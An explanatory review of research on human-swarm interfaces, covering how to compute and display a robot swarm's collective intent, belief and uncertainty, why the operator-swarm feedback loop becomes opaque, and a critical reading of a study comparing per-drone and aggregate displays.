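# Human-swarm interfaces that show collective intent and uncertainty

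## What a swarm is and what its operator needs to know

A human-swarm interface is the display and controls through which a person, the operator, supervises a large group of robots or software agents. The group is a swarm, or collective, if its members coordinate mainly through local rules and messages rather than a central plan; researchers often mean groups of 50 or more. The operator can influence the swarm but does not steer each member. Since no member holds a plan for the whole group, the interface has to infer from the members what the group favours, where it is heading and how sure it is.

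Roundtree, Cody and colleagues (2020) built a task of this kind in *Human-Collective Visualization Transparency*. One operator watches over four groups of 200 simulated drones in a city. Each group's drones look for sites within 500 metres of their hub, judge each site's value and return to report. The group has to settle on the most valuable site, move its hub there and choose again from the new position. It commits to a site once 60 of its 200 drones (30%, the quorum) favour it, and the hub starts to move once 100 do. The operator can add support for a site, make a group abandon one, or order the move once the group reaches the quorum. The operator must also keep two groups from moving to the same site.

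The screen could show each of the eight hundred drones as a dot, coloured by what the drone is doing. This would leave nothing out, but the operator would have to count dots to discover that the second group is about to commit to a poor site. A summary of each group would make that obvious, but it would hide the one drone that has stopped responding, and its designer would have to decide beforehand what counts as the state of a group.

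### Local rules and emergent behaviour

A robot in a swarm chooses its actions based on its own state and whatever is near it, including its neighbours. Kolling, Walker and colleagues (2015) use this to distinguish swarms from other multi-robot systems in *Human Interaction with Robot Swarms*, the first survey of the field. Robots in those other systems represent their goals explicitly, make individual and group plans, and take on different roles. A swarm robot could probably do nothing useful on its own.

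Flocking is the standard example. Reynolds devised Boids, a model with three rules, to animate flocks of birds. *LLM-Powered Swarms* (Rahman, Schranz and Hayat, 2025) describes the rules: each simulated bird steers away from neighbours that come too close (separation), moves towards the average position of the birds around it (cohesion) and adjusts its velocity to theirs (alignment). The birds form a flock, although no rule specifies one. Such group-level behaviour is called emergent.

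A related model by Couzin and colleagues surrounds each animal with zones of repulsion, orientation and attraction. The same rules can produce four distinct patterns, including circling and traveling in parallel, depending on the sizes of the zones and the starting conditions. An operator could therefore know all the rules, watch one member closely and still not know what the group is doing. *Re-Framing Transparency, Interpretability, and Explainability for Multi-Agent Systems*, by Woodgate, Collins and colleagues, makes the same point about multi-agent systems in general.

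### Spatial swarms and colonies

Honeybees looking for a new home behave in two different ways, which Roundtree and colleagues use to illustrate a distinction found throughout the field. First, part of the hive flies to a nearby branch, each bee keeping its distance from its neighbours and following their direction. At this stage the bees are a spatial swarm, a group that holds and moves in a formation. Communication is local and often implicit. For example, a bee that streaks through the cluster leads others to fly the same way.

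On the branch, the bees become a colony, a group that gathers reports in a shared place and reaches a decision. Scouts inspect possible nest sites and return to recruit other bees, which may recruit more, until one site has a quorum. Ants do some of this without meeting, by leaving chemical trails that other ants follow. Once the bees have decided, they take off and become a spatial swarm again. The drone groups in the opening task are also colonies while they choose, with the hub in place of the branch.

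*The Best-of-n Problem in Robot Swarms* treats the choice among a finite number n of options, such as nest sites, as a discrete problem. It treats agreement on a direction of travel as a continuous one, because there are infinitely many possible directions. An interface can therefore list a colony's options with a number beside each, but it can't list every direction a flock might take.

Teams of language-model agents, programs in which a language model plans and acts with tools, can resemble robot swarms. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes a "collaborative swarm" with no central control, whose members send frequent messages in many directions and divide a shared goal among themselves. These members are far more complicated than a bird in Boids, since they reason about the task and coordinate in ordinary language, as *Towards a Science of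 Collective AI* (2026) stresses. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses "swarm" only for many simple agents whose joint behaviour goes beyond the reasoning of any of them. Language-model agents are also much slower to run. When Rahman and colleagues replaced the three flocking rules with prompts to a language model, a simulation of three birds took about 300 times as long.

### Collective intent and collective belief

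Intent normally belongs to minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* (2013) defines its subject as the power of minds to be jointly directed at things such as objects, goals or values, and four groups of drones do not have that power. Philosophers also have a less demanding notion, the simple summative account, which holds that a group believes something if all or most of its members believe it. The same definition works for intending.

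The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* reports an objection from Margaret Gilbert: every member of a philosophy department might think it immoral to eat meat but keep quiet for fear of the others' response, and it seems wrong to call that the department's view. This is persuasive for human groups, but an interface designer can accept it and still count individual members' views, because the aim is to predict what the swarm will do. Unshared views still matter in a swarm, because a drone that favours a site cannot recruit others until it returns to the hub. A count of the drones' preferences may therefore include some they have not yet communicated to one another.

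Collective intent here means the outcome the group is moving towards. One way to compute it is to count how many members are in each state of commitment to each option. In the drone task, each drone is uncommitted, favouring a site, committed to a site or moving to it. If 130 of the 200 drones are uncommitted, 52 favour site 12 and 18 favour site 9, the group leans towards site 12, which has 26% support and is eight drones short of the quorum.

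A swarm's preference becomes a decision when it passes a threshold that somebody chose. *The Best-of-n Problem in Robot Swarms* defines a collective decision as a large majority M of the N robots favouring one option, with M ≥ (1 − δ)N and δ far below one half; if δ is zero, the swarm is unanimous. By that definition, a drone group that commits at 30% has not yet decided. A display that shows "decided" therefore needs to make clear which threshold it uses.

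The other way to compute intent is to find the state that the swarm converges on by following its rules. In the lecture slides *Human-Swarm Interaction*, Kolling describes the swarm's state as a point that moves towards an attractor, where it settles. All the starting points that lead to the same attractor make up its basin of attraction. This method suits a flock, which has no votes to count, and a computer can estimate the attractor by running the rules forward from the present state.

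For a colony, the two measures can differ. Drones return sooner from a nearby site than from a distant one, so the nearby site may collect early support just because it is close. *The Best-of-n Problem in Robot Swarms* describes the same bias in ants, which reinforce a short path more often than a long one although no ant measures either. One site can therefore be ahead in an early count while the rules are moving the group towards another. An operator deciding whether to step in would want both numbers.

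Collective belief is the group's combined estimate of some fact, and here the mathematics is more settled. Chin, Khaluf and Pinciroli (2022), in *Minimalistic Collective Perception with Imperfect Sensors*, had simulated robots estimate what fraction of a floor is black when their sensors sometimes misread a tile. Each robot first corrects for its own errors. If a sensor is right 80% of the time for both colours, a floor that is 60% black will look black in 56% of readings (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2), so a robot that sees 56% black reports 60%. It also computes a confidence α, for which Chin and colleagues use Fisher information, a measure of how tightly the readings pin down the answer. The robot then combines its estimate with those of its neighbours:

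x = (α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + … + αₖxₖ) / (α₁ + α₂ + … + αₖ)

This is an average weighted by each robot's confidence. For example, an estimate of 0.60 with confidence 300 and another of 0.50 with confidence 100 give 0.575, compared with an unweighted mean of 0.55.

If every robot can communicate with every other, they all arrive at the same x, which is the collective belief. In sparser networks each robot averages over only its own neighbours, so the robots no longer agree exactly, though errors stayed small in simulations by Chin and colleagues (a median below 0.05 for 100 robots). *Estimation of continuous environments by robot swarms* (2023) also allows for differences between its robots' estimates after they have reached a consensus by averaging. Robots are worse at estimating the swarm's own behaviour. According to *SyncSBC* (2026), these estimates often don't match what the swarm is doing and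 are prone to false positives, so its robots check their predictions against their neighbours'. An interface that queries only one robot therefore gets a poor sample of the collective belief.

### Situation awareness and the SAT model

Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness divides a person's knowledge of a changing environment into three levels: perceiving the basic elements, comprehending what they mean together and projecting what will happen next. For the drone operator, level 1 is seeing that 52 drones favour site 12. Level 2 is understanding that the group is close to committing to that site, although it has already found a better one. Level 3 is foreseeing that the group will reach its quorum before enough scouts have visited the better site.

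The Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model turns this into a list of what an interface should supply. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, define an agent's transparency as the quality of an interface that lets an operator comprehend the agent's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning. The list has three levels:

- Level 1 covers the agent's current state, goals and intentions, and the actions it proposes.
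- Level 2 covers the reasoning behind those actions and the constraints the agent took into account.
- Level 3 covers projected outcomes, the likelihood of success or failure, and the uncertainty of the projections.

Unlike Endsley's levels, those of SAT need not build on one another. An operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its expected result, without the reasoning. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a later restatement of SAT, describes the three levels as independent and still places uncertainty in level 3, although one of the experiments it reviews shows or hides uncertainty as a separate item.

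Chen and colleagues based the SAT model partly on a framework for agents with beliefs, desires and intentions, and it is easiest to apply when a single program holds a goal and a plan that it can display. A swarm holds neither, so even level 1 information has to be computed, using the counts or projections described above. Level 2 is harder, because the reason a group favours site 12 may be a long history of which drone recruited which. SAT describes what the operator needs to know but doesn't specify how to get that information from a swarm.

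Showing operators more information does not always help. Chen and colleagues expect workload, the mental effort of the task, to rise with the amount of information on the screen. They also expect transparency to lower trust when it shows that an agent is unreliable. Woodgate and colleagues point out that information can be available to observers without being meaningful or usable to them.

### Why there is an operator at all

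Swarm engineers mostly want their swarms to run autonomously, and sometimes that works better. Kolling describes a study in which 32 participants directed simulated robots that collected information from targets appearing on a map. In open environments, a simple autonomous swarm outscored the participants. On maps with more obstacles, the swarm's standard behaviours no longer had performance guarantees, but the participants adapted.

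The survey by Kolling and colleagues gives three reasons for keeping a human operator: the operator can notice and compensate for shortcomings in the autonomy, may have information that the swarm cannot get, and can pass on a change of mission. Kolling's slides add debugging, and Barca (2026), in *A review of human swarm interaction*, adds responsibility for decisions in high-risk tasks. The operator needs the display for all of these. For example, an operator who knows that site 12 is unsafe has to see that the swarm is drifting towards it, and one who has just changed the mission has to see whether the swarm is following the change.

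An operator "in the loop" takes part in low-level decisions, in the strictest case by approving each action before it happens. An operator "on the loop" supervises while the swarm acts and can step in. The first arrangement scales badly. If a person must authorise every weapon release, the effort grows in proportion to the number of robots, n. Kolling and colleagues write this as O(n), borrowing computer scientists' notation for the resources an algorithm needs. Drawing a search region on a map is a single act however many robots respond, so the effort is O(1). Splitting the swarm into k groups that need separate orders raises the effort to O(k).

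The drone task falls in between, since the operator watches four groups and eight decisions instead of 800 drones. Roundtree and colleagues ran it with two algorithms that gave the operator different roles. One could reach a decision alone, which left the operator on the loop. The other could search for sites but not build a consensus, so the operator had to build it and make every final choice.

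Barca warns that too little autonomy overloads a supervising operator, while too much leaves the operator underloaded, which can lead to complacency. In experiments with RoboLeader, a software agent that directs a team of robots on a person's behalf, people grew complacent when the agent was highly autonomous. Operators are unlikely to step in when needed if they have stopped watching or cannot tell from the screen that something is wrong.

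There is less evidence on what the screen should show than the number of prototypes suggests. In 2015, Kolling and colleagues wrote that there were few studies on how people could supervise swarms. Roundtree, Cody and colleagues (2020), in *Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions*, found only six evaluations of transparency for spatial swarms and one for colonies. *Human-Swarm Partnerships*, a systematic review of the human-factors literature, started with 143 articles and kept 55. By 2026, Barca had many more interfaces to review, including gesture, virtual-reality and brain-computer controls, but most researchers had tested theirs in simulation or with a small number of robots. Each project had also built its own interface, so their results are hard to compare.

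## How the loop between operator and swarm becomes opaque

An operator and a swarm form a feedback loop. The operator sends a command based on what the screen shows, the command changes the swarm, and the screen shows the result. The loop is opaque when the operator cannot see the collective state that a command will act on, or how the last command changed it. The operator can still send commands but will learn little from their results.

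Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012), in *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, ran an experiment that contains every step of such a loop. They had 21 people guide 40 simulated robots around a field 100 metres square to find hidden targets. Each robot could sense neighbours within four metres, and it reported its own position to the screen. The operator looked at the positions and broadcast a heading. Every robot misjudged the heading by a random amount, so the robots then averaged their headings with their neighbours' every two seconds until they agreed on a direction. Information can go missing at each of these steps:

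| Step | What can be lost |
|---|---|
| Members sense and interact | Facts about the whole group, such as whether it has split |
| Some members report | Members out of contact, and whatever has happened since the last report |
| The interface summarises | Differences within the group, such as a straggler or a second cluster |
| The operator judges | Which behaviour the motion belongs to, and how far along it is |
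| The operator commands | Part of the command, if some members miss or misread it |
| The swarm reacts and settles | The separate effect of the command, which mixes with motion already under way |

Information lost at one step of the loop affects the next. The summary display in Walker's (2017) doctoral thesis, *Improving Operator Recognition and Prediction of Emergent Swarm Behaviors*, marks the swarm's centre halfway between its extreme coordinates. If 199 robots are spread from 0 to 10 metres along a line and one has strayed to 50, the mark appears at 25 metres, where there are no robots, and an operator who relies on it will steer badly. Walker's display also draws an ellipse around the middle half of the swarm, which would reveal the problem.

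The operator's judgement is usually the slowest step in the loop. Hussein, Ghignone and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming*, describe the swarm's decision cycle as orders of magnitude faster than the human's, so the robots may make many rounds of local decisions while the operator makes one.

### No member knows the global state

No robot has a plan for the group or sees all of it, so each robot's own data can look normal when the group is in trouble. In the foraging experiment, for example, the averaging rule brings all the robots in a connected group to the same heading. If the swarm splits into two groups more than four metres apart, each group settles on its own heading. Every robot's heading still matches its neighbours', as it would in an intact swarm, so the split shows up only when somebody compares positions from both groups.

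A central computer can make that comparison if it receives every robot's position. Otherwise, a few robots have to act as leaders that gather information from the others and pass it on. Walker describes two ways for a swarm to pick these leaders. One spreads them through the group, so that nearly every robot is in direct contact with a leader. The other chooses at most eight robots on the edge, which together define the smallest ellipse around the swarm. A screen that shows only these edge robots gives a good outline, but a swarm packed into the middle of the ellipse would look the same as one spread evenly across it.

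### Partial and late reports

Walker calculates that if each of 200 robots sends two coordinates, a heading and a speed, at 16 bits each, one full update takes 12,800 bits. Many radio links can carry that several times a second, but a link to the deep ocean may not be able to. Distance also adds delay that no engineering can remove. A signal from Mars takes between 3 and 22 minutes to reach Earth.

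The robots' reports can also date from different moments. In one experiment that Walker reviews, the poorest of three displays updated one robot's position per second. Updating all 40 robots took at least 40 seconds, so the screen showed an arrangement that the swarm might never have been in. Operators found significantly fewer targets with this display than with a live view of every robot.

The operator of a robot colony normally receives only partial reports. *Moderating Operator Influence in Human-Swarm Systems* (Ashcraft, Goodrich and Crandall, 2019) simulates a honeybee-like swarm that searches for the best site around a hub. The robots can communicate only at short range, so their locations away from the hub are unknown. The screen shows how many robots leave and enter the hub in each direction and which sites they have reported, but the operator cannot tell a destroyed robot from one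 on a long trip.

Walker and colleagues measured the effect of delay in the foraging task. In one condition, the robots' reports and the operator's commands each took ten seconds to arrive, so the operator saw the first effect of a command 20 seconds after sending it. By then, robots moving at half a metre per second had gone ten metres. Participants found 16.7 of the 40 targets on average, compared with 19.9 without the delay.

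The operators also sent commands without waiting to see what the previous one had done. Besides headings, they could send an instruction that made the robots keep a spacing of 1.5 to 3 metres. Only 27% of these instructions came more than 20 seconds after a heading, when the heading's effect would have been visible.

### Similar motion from different internal states

Even with complete and immediate position reports, an operator could not be sure what the swarm was doing. In the honeybee-like swarm, a robot may leave the hub to explore at random or to assess a site that another robot has advertised. Heavy traffic to the east could therefore mean that the swarm is still searching there or that it has nearly chosen a site, and the operator could not tell which by counting departures.

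Moving swarms have a similar ambiguity. *Two Invariants of Human-Swarm Interaction* (Brown, Goodrich and colleagues, 2016) describes simulated robots that can settle into either a flock or a torus, a ring in which they circle endlessly. The same rules and parameters can produce either attractor, so the outcome depends on where the swarm starts and on any disturbance along the way. A band of robots curving to the left might be a flock changing direction, which will move on, or part of a ring about to close, which will stay where it is.

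Brown and colleagues argue that people naturally perceive a swarm's collective state, or attractor, and can manage swarms by managing attractors. They support this claim by showing that several of its consequences are true, but acknowledge that this doesn't prove it. Even if they are wrong, software can help identify the collective state. Kolling and colleagues report that small samples of robots' turning rates and local crowding can be enough to distinguish a flock from a torus.

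*Characterizing Human Perception of Emergent Swarm Behaviors* (Walker, Lewis and Sycara, 2016) tested how well people recognise three swarm behaviours from the robots' motion. The behaviours were flocking, rendezvous (robots gather) and dispersion (robots move apart). Seventy-two people, recruited online, each watched 24 videos of 2,048 simulated robots. Six videos showed each behaviour, and in the other six all the robots moved at random. Each video lasted 20 seconds, but participants could answer at any time. The full design is in Walker's thesis.

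In the videos of the three behaviours, some robots ignored their neighbours and moved at random. This noise started at 50% of the swarm for each behaviour. After a correct answer it rose halfway to 100%, so someone who kept answering correctly would see 50%, 75%, 87.5% and so on. After a wrong answer it fell halfway back to 50%.

On average, participants could still recognise a behaviour at 85.38% noise, when only about 300 of the 2,048 robots were following the rules. Rendezvous was significantly easier to recognise than the other two behaviours, which did not differ significantly from each other. People who watched for longer were better at recognising flocking, probably because a flock needs time to agree on a direction, though viewing time explained only about 16% of the variation. Several participants described unfocusing their eyes and waiting for a pattern to emerge.

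Participants identified videos of pure noise correctly less often than videos of any of the three behaviours, so they were prone to see organised behaviour where there was none. An operator with the same tendency might think a command had worked when the swarm was only moving at random.

The 85% figure is also close to a best case. The participants saw every robot without delay and had only a few possible answers, so lucky guesses could raise their scores. They had to name only the current behaviour, whereas an operator who recognises a flock still has to work out where it will go and when to intervene.

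### Commands that arrive before the swarm has settled

A robot working independently usually performs worse the longer its operator ignores it. Researchers call the time it can go unattended before its performance suffers its neglect tolerance. Swarms can have an opposite property, called neglect benevolence, which means that the swarm reaches a new goal sooner if the operator waits before giving the command. In *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014) formally defined this property, proved that it exists for a class of linear dynamical systems and gave an algorithm for finding the best time to give the command.

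The property can be written as follows. A swarm is moving towards one goal when its operator decides on another. Let s(τ) be the swarm's state after the operator has waited τ seconds, and let C(s) be the time the swarm needs to settle at the new goal if the command arrives when it is in state s. The total time is

T(τ) = τ + C(s(τ))

Neglect benevolence is present if T(τ) < T(0) for some τ > 0, meaning that waiting shortens the settling time by more than the length of the wait. The best time to issue the command is the τ that minimizes T.

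A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the swarm's state has two coordinates, x and y, and each moves toward its goal at a speed proportional to the distance left. The rate k is 0.2 per second for x and 2 per second for y. A distance d shrinks to d·e^(−kt) after t seconds, so it takes ln(d/0.1)/k seconds to get within 0.1 of the goal. The swarm starts at (4, 0) and is heading for (−4, 4), but the operator now wants it at (0, 0), to within 0.1 on each coordinate.

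If the operator commands the new goal at once, y is already in place, but x has to cover four units at the slow rate. That takes ln(40)/0.2, or about 18.4 seconds.

If the operator waits, x continues towards −4. Its position is −4 + 8e^(−0.2τ), which passes through 0 after about 3.5 seconds. By then y has moved almost all the way to 4, but y is fast and needs only about 1.8 seconds to return, so the total is about 5.3 seconds. Waiting helps because x starts eight units from the old goal and only four from the new one, so it sets off twice as fast towards the old goal and does not slow almost to a stop as it nears 0.

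The timing has to be fairly precise:

| Wait before the command (seconds) | Total time to reach the new goal (seconds) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 18.4 |
| 3 | 9.8 |
| 3.5 | 5.3 |
| 4 | 11.0 |
| 5.5 | 18.5 |

The optimal wait is about 3.3 seconds, for a total of 5.1, because x only has to be close to zero when y arrives. An operator who waits 5.5 seconds loses the whole benefit.

A display of positions barely shows this. The swarm starts four units from the new goal. After 3.5 seconds it is near (0, 4), also four units away, and the distance stays between about 4 and 4.3 units throughout. The operator sees no progress, although the time the swarm would need after a command has fallen from 18.4 seconds to 1.8.

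Now suppose x is the fast coordinate and y the slow one. The first picture is identical, but an immediate command takes only 1.8 seconds, and waiting 3.5 seconds raises the total to 18.5. The right choice depends on the rates, which the picture doesn't show.

An operator could learn something about the rates by watching the swarm move. After one second, y has covered 86% of the distance to its old goal and x only 18%. But the operator would have to know the old goal and do the calculation before the moment to act had passed. A real swarm also has far more than two coordinates. In the foraging experiment, how quickly the robots agreed on a heading depended on which of them could sense one another, and this changed as they moved. Nagavalli and colleagues therefore recommend automated aids that calculate when to act. However, *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing* (Nagavalli, Chien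 and colleagues, 2015) found that people can learn to approximate the best timing and that suitable displays help.

The proof covers linear systems, and the evidence from people steering a flock is less direct. In the foraging experiment, each new heading introduced errors that the robots needed several rounds of averaging to remove. When messages were delayed, participants sent an average of 17.8 headings instead of 27.8, and the swarm's network of neighbours was better connected. Walker and colleagues take this as a sign of neglect benevolence, since the delay made people give the swarm time to stabilise. But these participants also found fewer targets, so the experiment does not show that waiting improved their foraging.

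It does show that waiting involved a trade-off. Some participants often used the spacing instruction, which kept the swarm together and covered more ground but left larger heading errors. Others used it less and let the headings converge. Both groups found about the same number of targets. An operator who waits must also be able to tell whether the swarm is settling or failing.

### Human, swarm and interface as one system

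A better screen can't recover information that never reached it or make a swarm settle faster. This is a good reason to design the whole loop together, as *A Neuro-inspired Theory of Joint Human-Swarm Interaction* (Hasbach and Bennewitz, 2020) proposes. The paper starts from cognitive systems engineering, which focuses more on how a person and a machine achieve a goal jointly than on the exchanges between them.

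Hasbach and Bennewitz want the joint system to be adaptive, robust and scalable. An adaptive system copes with surprises, a robust one copes with expected problems such as losing some robots, and a scalable one lets robots join or leave during a mission. People are much better than swarms at adapting, while swarms are robust and scalable because they are decentralised. The difficulty is to add a central human without losing that robustness and scalability.

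The proposed solution, the "swarm-amplified human", treats the swarm as an extension of the operator's body. It is modelled on the central pattern generator, a neural circuit that produces stereotyped movements such as walking. Signals from the brain and feedback from the senses can modulate the circuit, but the brain does not have to direct each movement. Similarly, the operator would bias the behaviour of a swarm that responds to much of its surroundings by itself. In a firefighting example, a robot's sensor detects heat while a separate measurement shows that the operator is highly vigilant. Together, these signals switch nearby robots to an escape behaviour without an order from the operator.

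From this analogy they derive four predictions, one for each connection in the loop:

- **From the human:** interaction should be partly passive, like the automatic coordination of a body, but the operator should be able to understand it.
- **Into the swarm:** signals should spread from robot to robot through a flexible network and carry as little information as possible.
- **Out of the swarm:** global information should come from local interactions, with robots summarising what they pass on.
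- **To the human:** sight, touch and other senses should receive signals that match in place and time, as they do for a real body part.

Hasbach and Bennewitz offered these as hypotheses for later experiments. The third addresses the robots' lack of access to the global state, and the second would reduce the load on a weak link. The first could make the loop more opaque. If the robots flee because the operator tensed up, the operator may not realise that their own state was part of the cause. The comparison with a body is also weakest where delays are long, because people feel their hands move without a 20-second delay.

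A simulation by Ashcraft and colleagues provides some support for designing the loop as a whole. The simulated operator knew about a good site but not about the traps around it, and drew robots there with a virtual beacon. With a weak beacon, which attracted only robots already exploring nearby, the swarm lost at most 21% of its robots. With a stronger one, which also redirected robots waiting at the hub, it lost at least 80%. The operator knew the same amount in both cases, so limiting the power of the command prevented much of the damage that missing information would otherwise have caused, although the same limit would also hold back an operator who was right.

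Hasbach, now publishing as Rockbach, has developed the idea further. In *The Design of Self-Organizing Human-Swarm Intelligence*, Rockbach and Bennewitz argue that the joint system should balance central and decentralised control, and they report a computational experiment in which the swarm itself serves as the interface. In *Extended Swarming*, Rockbach (2026) adds a user study of whether people feel that they control a swarm "body" and that it belongs to them. Those feelings matter to the theory, but an operator could have both and still misjudge what the swarm will do next.

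*Centralized Control Architecture for Human-Supervised Mission-Critical Unmanned x Systems Swarms* (2026) recommends central control for critical missions, with a system that generates reasons and confidence measures for the person monitoring it. The interface can display a central controller's plan, but the controller is also a single point of failure, which decentralised swarms are meant to avoid.

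## Showing which option a collective favours

A computer can count the preferences of a colony's members, even though the colony has no plan for an interface to display. Roundtree and colleagues compared two ways of showing this count, using the drone task from the first section, with one operator and four groups of 200 drones. One display drew every drone, and the other drew only totals. People who saw the totals understood the situation much better, though it is less clear that the totals were the reason.

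### From one drone's preference to a group's decision

Each drone is in one of four states. An uncommitted drone explores the city, and other drones can recruit it while it is inside the hub. A drone that favours a site periodically reassesses the site's value and tries to recruit others at the hub. It becomes committed when the site reaches the quorum of 60 supporters, or when it meets another committed drone. At 100 supporters, the drones start executing the decision by moving the hub.

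Support for a site grows at an uneven rate because each recruit can recruit others, so a site with some supporters tends to gain more. Commitment spreads between drones in a similar way. An operator who wants a different outcome needs to notice the trend while the numbers are still small, because nobody can influence the group once it starts to move.

Nearby sites can have a large advantage in recruiting. Suppose two drones fly at the same speed and spend no time at their sites. One that favours a site 100 metres away can make four round trips while the other makes one to a site 400 metres away, so it has four times as many chances to recruit. The decision model in the main experiment compensates with a delay that takes distance into account and with more frequent exchanges between drones at the hub.

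A complete description of the four groups requires 16 counts of drones by state, the values of up to 16 sites, and up to 64 support figures, one for each pairing of a group with a site. Many of the 64 are always zero because only some sites are within range of more than one hub.

### Two displays of the same groups

Roundtree and colleagues call the first display the Individual Agents interface. Its map shows every drone as a dot, coloured yellow if the drone is uncommitted, green if it favours a site, and blue if it is committed or executing. Hubs are rectangles with Roman numerals, and sites are rectangles with ordinary numbers. A site stays white until two drones have assessed it, then turns a green that is brighter for higher-value sites. When the operator clicks on a hub, coloured borders mark the sites within its range. A white border means the group favours the site, yellow means it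 currently doesn't, and red means it has abandoned the site on the operator's orders.

The operator has to infer which site a drone favours from movement, because the colour of the drone's dot doesn't show it. Green drones flying back and forth form a visible stream between the hub and their site.

The second display, the Collective interface, shows each hub as a rectangle with four quadrants marked U, F, C and X, one for each state. A quadrant becomes whiter as more drones enter that state. Each site is a square with a green top half that gets brighter with the site's value and a blue bottom half that gets brighter with support. A site gains a blue outline when support passes 30%. When the group begins to move, its outline turns green and travels from the hub to the new site. With all 16 sites on the map, the operator sees 48 shaded patches instead of 800 dots.

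In the first section's example, 130 drones are uncommitted, 52 favour site 12 and 18 favour site 9. The individual display shows 130 yellow dots and 70 green ones, with a thicker green stream towards site 12. The abstract display shows a bright U, a dimmer F and two dark quadrants, and site 12 is a stronger blue than site 9. Neither picture shows that site 12 is eight drones short of the quorum, so the operator has to right-click to find out. On both displays, right-clicking a hub opens a window with the number of drones in each state, and right-clicking a site opens one with each group's percentage of support.

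The abstract display also doesn't identify which group most favours a site when several groups can reach it. The blue half of the site's icon shows only the level of that group's support. An operator looking at a bright blue site between hubs I and III can't tell from the icon which group is about to move there. Operators need to know this because two groups must not choose the same site. With the dots, they can follow the stream back to its hub.

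### The results

Thirty-three people at Oregon State University used the individual display, and 28 at Vanderbilt University used the abstract one. Roundtree and colleagues excluded five of the Oregon participants, four because the software failed and one because the procedure was inconsistent, which left 28 for each display. Everyone did two trials of about ten minutes each, an easy one with valuable sites near the hubs and a hard one with valuable sites further away. The analysis covers the first twelve decisions per person, or 336 for each display.

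While they worked, participants answered one question a minute about the situation. Five questions tested perception ("What collectives are investigating Target 3?"), four tested comprehension ("Which Collective has achieved a majority support for Target 7?") and three tested projection ("Will support for Target 1 decrease?").

| Measure | Individual drones | Abstract display | Significant difference |
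|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, all questions | 65.3% | 89.9% | Yes |
| Perception | 58.6% | 91.7% | Yes |
| Comprehension | 72.3% | 88.4% | Yes |
| Projection | 65.5% | 89.9% | Yes |
| Group moved to the best site | 75.0% | 88.4% | Yes |
| The same, hard decisions only | 66.2% | 81.4% | Yes |
| Mean value of the chosen site (67 to 100) | 90.3 | 92.1 | No |
| Minutes per decision | 4.3 | 4.0 | Yes |
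| Mental demand | 19.3 | 23.6 | Yes |
| Overall workload | 62.1 | 57.1 | No |

The gap is widest for perception. People who could see every drone had more trouble reporting basic facts about the groups than people who could see none. One reason may be that they had to search for the answers. With the individual display, participants did slightly better on perception questions about objects near where they were already clicking, although the correlation was weak (r = −0.18).

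With the abstract display, the groups moved to the best available site in 297 of 336 decisions, compared with 252 for the individual display, yet the average value of the chosen sites rose by less than two points. A near miss counts as a complete failure on the first measure but scores almost as well as the best site on the second. With either display, at least half the chosen sites had a value of 95 or more. The choice of display therefore made little practical difference if the second-best site would serve the mission nearly as well, but it mattered a good deal if only the best would do. This is especially so because people using the individual display found the best site only slightly more often than simulated groups with no operator, which found it about 74% of the time.

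The statistical tests for choices and decision times treat one person's twelve decisions as if they came from twelve different people. This makes differences look more certain than they are. The gap in best-site choices is probably large enough to remain significant after a correction, but the saving of about 20 seconds per decision may not be. The tests on the questions don't have this problem because they count each person once.

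The workload figures come from the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire that divides workload into six scores. Mental demand was significantly higher with the abstract display. Roundtree and colleagues suggest this may be because people had to work out what a group was doing without seeing it move. Overall workload was about five points lower with the abstract display, but the work may not have been lighter, because the whole drop came from the performance score. That score fell from 10.7 with the individual display to 5.1 with the abstract one, while the other five scores together rose slightly.

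The higher score probably means that people using the individual display felt they had performed worse, although Roundtree and colleagues interpret it as the opposite. The six scores add up to the total, so a high performance score adds to workload, and the standard questionnaire runs from good performance to poor. Participants with the individual display also gave slightly lower ratings of their ability to choose the best site on a separate scale from one to seven (5.3 against 5.5). With the abstract display, people seem to have felt more successful even though the task took more thought.

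### Other explanations for the difference

Participants were not randomly assigned to a display. The two groups came from different universities and took part in separate evaluations, with different software and screens. They did not differ significantly in spatial reasoning, computer use or video game experience, but other differences could have affected the results.

One such difference was how much practice participants had. In a follow-up paper, Roundtree and colleagues explain that the Vanderbilt participants also did a trial with another decision model. The order of the two trials was random, so some had completed a full trial with the abstract display before the trial used in the comparison. The Oregon participants had only their practice sessions.

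The windows are a more serious complication, because they gave users of both displays the same exact numbers. Sixteen of the study's 24 questions relied on information in them. People using the abstract display kept the window for the site that the collective eventually chose open for 30.6% of the decision time, compared with 21.6% for people using the individual display. The abstract display's users may have answered well because they read the numbers, with little help from the shaded icons.

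When operators answered, objects covered slightly more of the abstract display (31.4%) than of the individual one (30.1%). All 800 drones take up about 51,000 pixels, or 2.5% of the screen, which is less than any two windows cover. Removing the dots therefore freed very little space, though it also removed 800 moving objects that might distract an operator. The experiment did not include a plain table of each group's support for each site, which might have worked as well as the icons.

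Other evidence suggests that the icons were hard to read. The blue outline was meant to make the quorum obvious, but operators who ordered a group to move did not do so significantly sooner with the abstract display. They gave the order an average of 39 seconds after the quorum with that display and 41 seconds after it with the individual one.

Operators could also order a group to abandon a site. With the abstract display, 43.6% of the sites they abandoned were the best available, compared with 32.4% with the individual display. This difference wasn't significant either, but both figures are high for an order meant to reject poor sites. Roundtree and colleagues suspect that a green patch covering only half the icon did not make a site's value stand out enough. Operators may also have abandoned some good sites deliberately, to save them for another group.

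A few operators repeated the order to abandon a site, although once was enough. They may have seen in the window that support had not fallen to zero. Drones receive messages only inside the hub, so a few that got lost when the hub moved never received the order and kept visiting the abandoned site. Roundtree and colleagues recommend showing zero support as soon as the operator gives the order. This would match what operators expect, but the display would be wrong while some drones still supported the site. Showing that the group has accepted the order but that, for example, three drones have not yet received it would prevent the confusion and keep the display accurate.

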